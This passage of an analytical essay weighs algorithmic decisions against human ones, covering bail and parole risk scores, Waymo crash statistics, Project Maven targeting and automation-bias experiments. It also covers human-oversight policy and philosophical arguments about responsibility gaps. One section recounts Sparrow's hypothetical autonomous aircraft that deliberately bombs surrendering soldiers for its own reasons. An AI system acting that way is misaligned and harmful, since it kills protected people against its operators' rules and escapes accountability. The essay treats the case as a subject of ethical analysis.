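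Meehl also described the best case for letting a person override a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. A parole board could have seen that Calvin Alexander was nearly blind and in a wheelchair, but Louisiana law gave it no power to act on this. Meehl and his followers warned that experts find such exceptions far more often than they should. That is a good reason to keep exceptions rare, but it hardly justifies banning them completely, as Louisiana did.

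### The people whom nobody released

The best-known modern comparison in criminal justice is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used more than 750,000 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. When judges decided whether to release a defendant before trial, state law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, and tested it on cases not used in training.

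The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. In a simulation, the program could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% while detaining the same number of people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. The paper calls missed appearances "crime" for short, which has misled some of its readers. The program could also reduce racial disparities in detention and still do better than the judges.

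These numbers depend on how the missing-outcome problem is handled, because nobody knows whether a person the judge detained would have come to court if released. The program may recommend releasing a man with a short record, but the judge may have detained him because of something in the courtroom that the data doesn't contain.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using differences between judges, who were assigned cases more or less at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000, and 104 miss court. The program picks the 100 people it rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 900. All 100 were released, so their outcomes are known. If 45 of them missed court, detaining all 100 would have left 800 people free and 90 missed appearances, fewer than the stricter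 judge's 104 at the same release rate.

This method can test the effect of detaining more defendants, but not of releasing people whom even lenient judges jailed, and the headline figures include such releases. To estimate their effect, the researchers assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. When they instead assumed that the detained defendants were more dangerous than those facts indicated, the gains shrank but did not disappear. The evidence that judges misjudge risk is therefore strong, but the 41.9% figure is an estimate for a policy that no court has tried.

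Parole provides a partial check, because most prisoners whom a board refuses are eventually released anyway. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus predicted the arrests of people released in New York from 2012 to 2015, and tested the predictions on prisoners who were refused parole and later finished their sentences. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. But Louisiana now uses the same type of prediction to keep people from a hearing. A formula can rank prisoners by risk more accurately than a board, but lawmakers still have to choose how much risk to accept.

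Both of these studies simulated decisions. Richard Berk, a statistician who helped develop risk forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board, studied their effect on the board's actual decisions. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (2017) found no change in the overall release rate. But the board released a different mix of prisoners, and the balance of evidence suggested fewer arrests afterwards, for both violent and nonviolent crimes. Members could still disagree with the forecasts, so this is evidence for giving forecasts to a board, not for replacing the board with them.

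By contrast, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that the COMPAS software predicted reoffending about as accurately as people with no legal training. People recruited online read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data. Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average, and the majority vote of about 20 people was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time on the same defendants. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time, so neither the crowd nor the software was very accurate.

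Unlike judges, the volunteers saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they were right. When Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment without that feedback, or with more information to read, the formulas did better than the people. Dressel and Farid's other result, which has held up better, was that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose questionnaire can draw on 137 items. A prisoner could check a two-item formula in a minute, so it is hard to justify a secret one by its accuracy.

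### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Driving has no exact equivalent of the missing-outcome problem, because people and software both drive and their crashes leave evidence. The difficulty is counting the same kind of crash for both.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with nobody behind the wheel. The taxis' rate of injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and their rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types. The authors work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data.

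*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a newer study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded the work and is itself funded by car insurers. The study used the crash reports that companies must send to the federal road safety regulator. These include minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report, while people in the United States fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and kept only the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They compared these with police records from the same four urban areas, excluding freeways, and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

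The table converts their rates into the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 |
| Crashes with a known, nonfatal injury | 14 | 74 |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 22 |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 22 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 2 or 3 |
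| Fatal crashes | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are strong evidence. The numbers in the last two are too small to support a conclusion. Average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of covering this distance without a fatal crash. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, which show about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 its benchmark predicts.

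The size of the reduction in injury crashes depends on the benchmark for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS study gives 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, while the IIHS figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on both benchmarks, by 90% on Waymo's and 76% on the IIHS's.

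Injury figures also favour Waymo because nearly half the taxis in the 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared all the driverless operators' crashes with those of human drivers and found that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written reports. The model classified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact indicated that it was. Teoh and his colleagues read the reports themselves, but they too had to rely on companies' descriptions of their own crashes.

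The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. British law requires automated vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, and neither study measured how safe such a driver is. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS study counts only collisions, which means the study leaves out incidents in which taxis passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

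Waymo's record also doesn't extend to driverless cars in general. Other companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate a comparable rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A regulator who approved it because "driverless cars are safer" would be relying on evidence from a different system.

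### Tanks in the snow

Armed forces publish far less, and the best-known figures on Project Maven come from a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson in February 2024. In the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. One officer said he could approve 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it.

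A commander might reasonably accept a less accurate tool that searches a much larger area, if someone checks what it finds. But a single percentage doesn't separate missed tanks from tractors mistaken for tanks, and the second error is the one that kills civilians. The figures are also almost three years old, a long time in image recognition, so today's system may do much better. No newer side-by-side comparison appears to be public, and Manson's 2026 book adds only older results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the book says that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%.

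Identifying a tank is also only part of a targeting decision. Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road at Barisha, and the dispute is about who was in it. A more useful measure would be how many civilians died in strikes with and without the software.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tried to get closer to that measure. The article is a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. It covers Somalia, where the U.S. military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date.

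| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

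Maven could have contributed to both, because its purpose was to find more targets faster. But the rules for strikes also changed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". US forces could then attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before they had generally needed to show that the person threatened the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike.

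The design can't separate the two causes. It compares one country before and after the software arrived, but the looser rules came nine months earlier, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules while the "after" period has only loose ones. Comparing just those nine months with what followed would help, though it would leave few strikes to count. A better study would label each strike by whether Maven had contributed to it, but that information is secret or may not exist. When reporters asked about particular airstrikes, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether they had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

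Shabibi's article concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but it does not conclude that Maven caused the deaths. The finding matters because supporters of military AI often promise greater precision, and the military has not published the data that could confirm it.

### Who answers for the remaining errors?

Suppose Anna Lund's housing office reviews 1,000 honest tenants four times a year. Clerks wrongly suspend 10% of them at each review, more or less at random. A new program wrongly suspends only 5%, so it makes 200 mistakes a year instead of 400. But it suspends the same 50 tenants every time, because it processes their seasonal wages incorrectly. Those 50 people receive no allowance all year, whereas under the clerks about a third of tenants lose at least one payment but hardly anyone loses all four.

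The program is twice as good by the usual measure. Whether it is better for tenants depends on how quickly somebody finds the common cause of its mistakes, which can be easier to fix than 400 unrelated ones. Waymo's school bus recall updated the whole fleet at once. Robodebt was just as consistent, but the government took more than four years to stop it.

If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, keeping its taxis off the road until they never crash would lead to more injuries. But a company can keep its cars on the road and still be required to explain a crash and compensate the victim. Hospitals let a surgeon with an excellent record continue to operate, but the surgeon must still answer to a patient who has the wrong kidney removed, because the record has no bearing on whether that patient deserves an explanation.

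After an airstrike killed Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi, a student, the US military confirmed that the strike had killed a man and wrote to his family. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the two-line letter expressed condolences but took no explicit responsibility for his death.

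## Does a person who approves a recommendation really decide?

Organisations that automate a decision often keep a person to approve it, and that person is the obvious one to hold accountable for any remaining errors. In March 2026, Admiral Cooper wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a person can be responsible for final approval without being in a position to refuse it.

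Suppose Anna Lund's housing office makes a clerk approve every suspension. To do more than sign, the clerk needs:

- time to read the file;
- information that doesn't come from the score, such as payslips;
- the competence to spot a wrong score, for instance by knowing how seasonal wages appear in tax records;
- the authority to refuse;
- no penalty for refusing.

The last condition can fail even if nobody threatens the clerk. An office discourages refusals if it requires a written explanation for each one but lets the clerk approve with one click. Refusing is also riskier, because a clerk who approves a wrong suspension can point to the score, while one who refuses a correct suspension can point only to their own judgement.

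### The fire that pilots remembered

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran the best-known early experiments on automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), they and Mark Burdick had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. Half used only the gauges, and the other half also had a computer aid that announced when something needed a response. The students knew the gauges were always right and the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

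Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a simulator that gave a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut down the engine even though their other instruments looked normal, and about two thirds later remembered a second sign of fire that had never appeared. So even when approvers sincerely say they checked a recommendation, that is weak evidence that they did. The same caution applies to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military. Participants often questioned the machine's moral understanding, and none reported following its advice blindly.

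Part of the problem is that approving a recommendation is different from doing the work. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a control task in which the computer took over different parts of the job. Under normal conditions, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. An approver may go months without doing the work before the first serious error.

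Making approvers answerable can reduce this bias, at least when they can check the recommendation against other information. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

### Random advice about whom to kill

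Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who could not check the advice they were given. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half the rounds, so its advice was worthless. It had told participants that it could be wrong, and the instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

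| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's form made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room influenced people no more than one on a screen, and online participants still changed their answers 65% of the time when a version of the robot displayed its opinion in a text box.

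The people who changed their answers had been much less confident in them than those who held firm, and nobody told participants how often they or the robot had been right. It is reasonable to defer to a partner you believe is competent if you can barely remember an image, so these people weren't simply gullible. The experiment shows that an approver adds little when they have only a faint memory to check a recommendation against. Holbrook and his co-authors say their task does not resemble real military procedures.

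Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was attributed to an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer to match the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Some of these changes followed correct advice, so the rates measure reliance on the AI, which is not always a mistake.

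In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for skill and other differences. Cadets also responded more to whether the adviser had been extensively tested than to whether it was a machine.

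Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, which is about the rate expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to trust themselves over an adviser. The public also took the test three years before the cadets. The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time probably exaggerates their resistance. It covers 516 cadet trials, roughly the number of easier rounds in which a cadet received any AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

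People followed bad advice far less often in the aircraft test than in the drone simulation, even allowing for differences in counting. The most likely reason is that people in the aircraft test could compare the picture with a guide.

### Professionals at their own work

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it covered and none in four others. Five of the nine gave unfamiliar tasks to paid online workers, who have little reason to try hard. In all four that found no bias, experts did a task that suited their own work.

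In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

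A large language model can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 85% on a set of written cases, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. The trial was small, and the doctors couldn't examine the patients or order more tests.

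More time doesn't always solve the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier experiments found mixed results on whether time pressure increases the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

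Long use of a system can also weaken a reviewer's independence. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed the AI. So if an office tests its clerks by hiding the system's scores for a week, the clerks may already have learned to reproduce them.

### Judges and caseworkers who resist

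Outside the laboratory, officials often ignore scores. Megan Stevenson, the economist who criticised Louisiana's parole score, and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One reason was that they tended to be lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence and the tool predicted only reoffending.

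In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a tool rated as low or moderate risk, but let judges override it. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate rating. Judges in counties with larger white populations also adopted the lenient default more readily. Judges' freedom to reject the recommended default therefore added to racial disparities.

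Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that a recommendation does more than inform a judge. Kentucky judges became more lenient in borderline cases when the tool recommended leniency, which is consistent with the idea that the recommendation protected them from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. A judge who went against the tool would not have that protection.

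The best field evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

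Reviewers in the same county also reduced a racial disparity. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) estimates that investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points if staff had followed the tool alone. The actual difference was 9 points.

Randomised evidence from a court is rarer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment in some of about 1,900 cases, chosen at random. The assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, a later analysis by members of the same team, found that it didn't make cash bail decisions more accurate either, and that replacing the judge with the score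 or with a large language model would have made them worse. These results are a useful check on the New York bail simulation, in which a program did better than judges, but they don't contradict it, because the Wisconsin tool was a simple points score.

### When does an override help?

Suppose a score puts 800 of 1,000 families in the right group and 200 in the wrong one. A reviewer who overrides 100 scores at random corrects 20 mistakes and creates 80, on average. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of the scores the reviewer rejects are wrong.

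| Share of scores that are wrong | How much better than chance the reviewer must be at finding them |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 times |
| 5% | 10 times |
| 1% | 50 times |

The Allegheny staff had information that could reveal an error, which people who have only the same facts as the formula usually lack. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 online workers to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or face a new arrest. Those who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate they or the score had been. In response to the score, they also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

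The table implies that a reviewer's task gets harder as software improves. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, adds to the difficulty. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more of this bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A clerk who has approved 99 correct suspensions has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

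The calculation also changes if one mistake is much worse than the other. If the clerk wrongly refuses to suspend Lund's payments, the office may overpay her for another month. If an officer wrongly refuses a strike on a warehouse, the target may still be there tomorrow, but a wrongly approved strike can't be reversed. In such a case, the officer should refuse even when the recommendation is probably right.

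### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A single approver working all 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds per target. Twenty teams splitting the targets equally and working the same hours would have had about 29 minutes for each. The public doesn't know how many people approved targets or how they divided the work, so either figure could be far from the actual time.

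The pace also fell after the first day. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) reported an official count of more than 2,000 US targets in four days. That leaves about 330 a day after the first, which would give the same 20 teams nearly an hour and a half per target. Even a single person approving every target would have had over four minutes for each, far longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described for Lavender. Kahn and her co-authors think the 20-second figure was probably wrong.

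A stronger reply is that much of the checking happened before the war. Central Command already had its own list of targets, and Israel brought a bank of thousands more to joint planning, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*.

Prior checking could make a large difference. Suppose staff had already vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets, and each of these needed only a five-minute check on the day. The 20 teams would spend 4,000 of their 28,800 team-minutes on them, leaving about two hours for each of the other 200. But the school in Minab would probably have received only the five-minute check, because the compound had been in the database for years, and an approver who used that time to confirm the coordinates would have confirmed the wrong building.

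An approval stops being valid when the facts behind it change. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that after strikes in Gaza killed civilians, reviews often found that Hamas had once used the building but had since left, and families had moved in. The army rechecked its targets, but not often enough. A guest commentary from RUSI argues that the failure at Minab was of the same kind, because no step in the process required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate.

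In July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would write the condition of independent information into law, but a non-AI source can also be wrong. The official target database was a non-AI source, and it recorded the school as part of a naval base. A recent satellite image would have been a better check, even if software had helped to analyse it.

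Supporters of the Maven Smart System say it gives people more time to think. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, as saying staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. The same article describes exercises in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. If Cukor's percentages applied exactly to that cell, its analysis took the equivalent of about 60 people, so a team of 20 would have saved all the collecting and two thirds of the analysis. His percentages were surely rough, and better displays can speed up analysis too. But the time saved helps an approver only if commanders don't spend it on more targets.

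### Does a duty to oversee protect anyone?

Many governments respond to these risks by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green, who carried out the risk-score experiment with Chen, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that most do harm. His first objection is that the great majority of research finds that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They can't reliably tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and they may use their discretion unfairly.

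His second objection is to what happens when legislators assume otherwise. An agency that would hesitate to let a faulty system act alone may be more comfortable adopting it if a clerk has to approve its output. When the system causes harm, the clerk is the nearest person to blame, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The rule then protects the vendor that built the system and the officials who bought it from blame. In the housing office, the manager could keep the threshold at 70 and discipline whichever clerk signed Lund's suspension.

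The best defence of oversight rules begins with Allegheny County, where no one had planned for the fault in the scores and screeners limited the damage because they could question a score on the spot. Developers can test software only for failures they have thought of. Guaranteeing someone the power to refuse a recommendation also leaves room for exceptional cases such as Calvin Alexander's. And much of the evidence for Green's first objection comes from volunteers who had no professional knowledge and no facts beyond those in the formula. Screeners are in a much better position because they have that knowledge and can learn more from the caller.

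This defence supports review under good conditions, but many rules require only that there be a reviewer. Green doesn't propose removing people either. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. They would then submit that case to public review. Kahn and her co-authors argue that if armed forces instruct staff, through standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error comes from the organisation's decision, and calling it the operator's bias would be misleading.

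Such evidence needn't be expensive to collect. Airport security managers project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to measure how many the screeners find. The housing office could give its clerks some files with scores it knows are wrong, count how many they reject, and cancel any resulting suspension before it affects a tenant. If the clerks approve nearly all of these files, the manager can no longer cite their signatures as a safeguard and will have to explain why the office still relies on those signatures.

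## Can a harmful decision leave nobody responsible?

Suppose the housing office runs that test, its clerks reject most of the false scores, and its supplier has checked the program just as carefully. The program still stops Anna Lund's allowance because it has learned a misleading pattern in tenants' records that nobody knew about, and she loses her flat. Some philosophers argue that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a harm like this. They call this a responsibility gap, and expect more such gaps as machines learn more from their own experience.

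### Four meanings of "responsible"

*The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A captain gets drunk and wrecks a ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the lives and property lost.

The captain caused the wreck, as a storm might have done. The captain also deserves blame, unless the drinking came from an illness that left no real choice. The employer owes compensation, even though it was the captain who was drunk. The captain also had a duty, as captain, to look after the ship and explain its loss, which would apply even if a storm had sunk it.

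These kinds of responsibility can apply to different people or things. The program caused Lund's loss, the office may owe her the missing payments, and its director may have to explain what happened, even if none of them deserves blame. Much of the dispute about responsibility gaps is over which kind of responsibility is missing.

### Machines that keep learning

The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article by a programmer who had turned to philosophy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

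1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Some machines change their own rules while in use, in response to surroundings that their makers can't foresee.
3. The makers and operators of such machines therefore lack enough control over some of what the machines do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold any of these people responsible for those actions.

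One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its settings since it left the factory. Engineers also couldn't remove all such errors without stopping the lift from learning, because it learns by trial and error.

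This is a good reason not to blame the manufacturer for that particular delay. But the manufacturer chose to sell a lift that would sometimes strand people, and the building's owner chose to install it. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a maker could be responsible for selling such lifts without warning of the dangers. In another footnote, he dismisses statistics on how well lifts perform because they can't guarantee that a lift won't make a mistake. That is true, but an owner needs such figures to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

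Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the argument too broad. Premise 1 is plausible for blame but not for compensation. Hart's shipping company had no control over how much the captain drank, and strict liability for defective products doesn't depend on fault either. Premise 2 also doesn't apply to some of the most harmful systems used so far. Robodebt, for example, used a fixed rule that any official could have checked on paper.

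### A weapon that chooses

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft recognises the surrender and attacks for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. The attack would be a war crime if a human pilot had carried it out.

Sparrow considers whom a court could try. The programmers may have warned the armed forces that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and it may since have learned to make choices they could not predict. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target it attacked. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way people found morally compelling. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes choices that no commander fully controls but is too young to be held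 responsible for them.

Sparrow adds that fighting a war justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths, so using an autonomous weapon is wrong if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes. An army could declare the commander responsible anyway, but it would risk punishing the commander for a choice the machine made.

Sparrow's argument depends on how autonomous the weapon is. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as for artillery shells that land off target. Nobody is responsible only if the machine chooses its targets for reasons of its own, and Sparrow leaves open whether any machine will do so. As far as outsiders know, systems such as Maven and Lavender rank possible targets and leave the attack to people, so Sparrow's main argument doesn't excuse their users. Sparrow does ask, however, whether a pilot is still responsible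 for a decision based on a computer's false picture of the battle. That depends largely on whether the pilot could have checked the picture.

### The wish to punish

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a related problem he called the retribution gap. People who suffer harm tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many moral and legal philosophers think this attitude is right. Robots will cause more harm as people use them for more tasks. But a robot can't deserve punishment, and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it either. Victims will then want somebody punished when nobody deserves it.

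Compensation doesn't close this gap, since a bereaved family can accept a payment and still want a trial. One danger is that the public will settle for blaming the operator, who is in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Danaher's argument explains well why people might do this, but it doesn't show that technology has created a new kind of injustice, because a landslide can also leave people angry with nobody to punish. A family can't know that nobody deserves punishment until someone has investigated.

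### Control through orders

Himmelreich (2019) challenges the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes unjustified harm. Himmelreich argues that officers can be responsible for an outcome because they are in command, even if the weapon selects the target.

An invented example shows why this is plausible. A weapon misidentifies one in 500 civilian trucks as military, and 2,000 civilian trucks use a road each day. A commander who sends the weapon there for a day should expect it to hit about four of them. The commander can't know which ones, but can avoid these wrongful strikes by deciding not to send the weapon.

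Here the commander knows the weapon's error rate. But if the weapon fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the commander could not have known about the danger, despite controlling whether the weapon flew. Blame normally requires both control and knowledge, so Himmelreich's reply shrinks the responsibility gap considerably but does not close it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machine. For example, they can object to what a system does, demand an explanation or correct the system without first finding someone who fully controlled it.

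Tigard is right that such gaps are not new. Matthias describes an older kind of case in which a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. But a broader idea of responsibility doesn't give Danaher's victims anyone who deserves punishment. Correcting the program might help the next tenant, but Lund would still want to know who will pay for her loss.

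### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose closing the gap by agreement. A person who takes a prestigious post, such as general, would accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous machine does, even if that agreement is the only link between the person and the machine. Britain's law on automated vehicles does something similar with companies.

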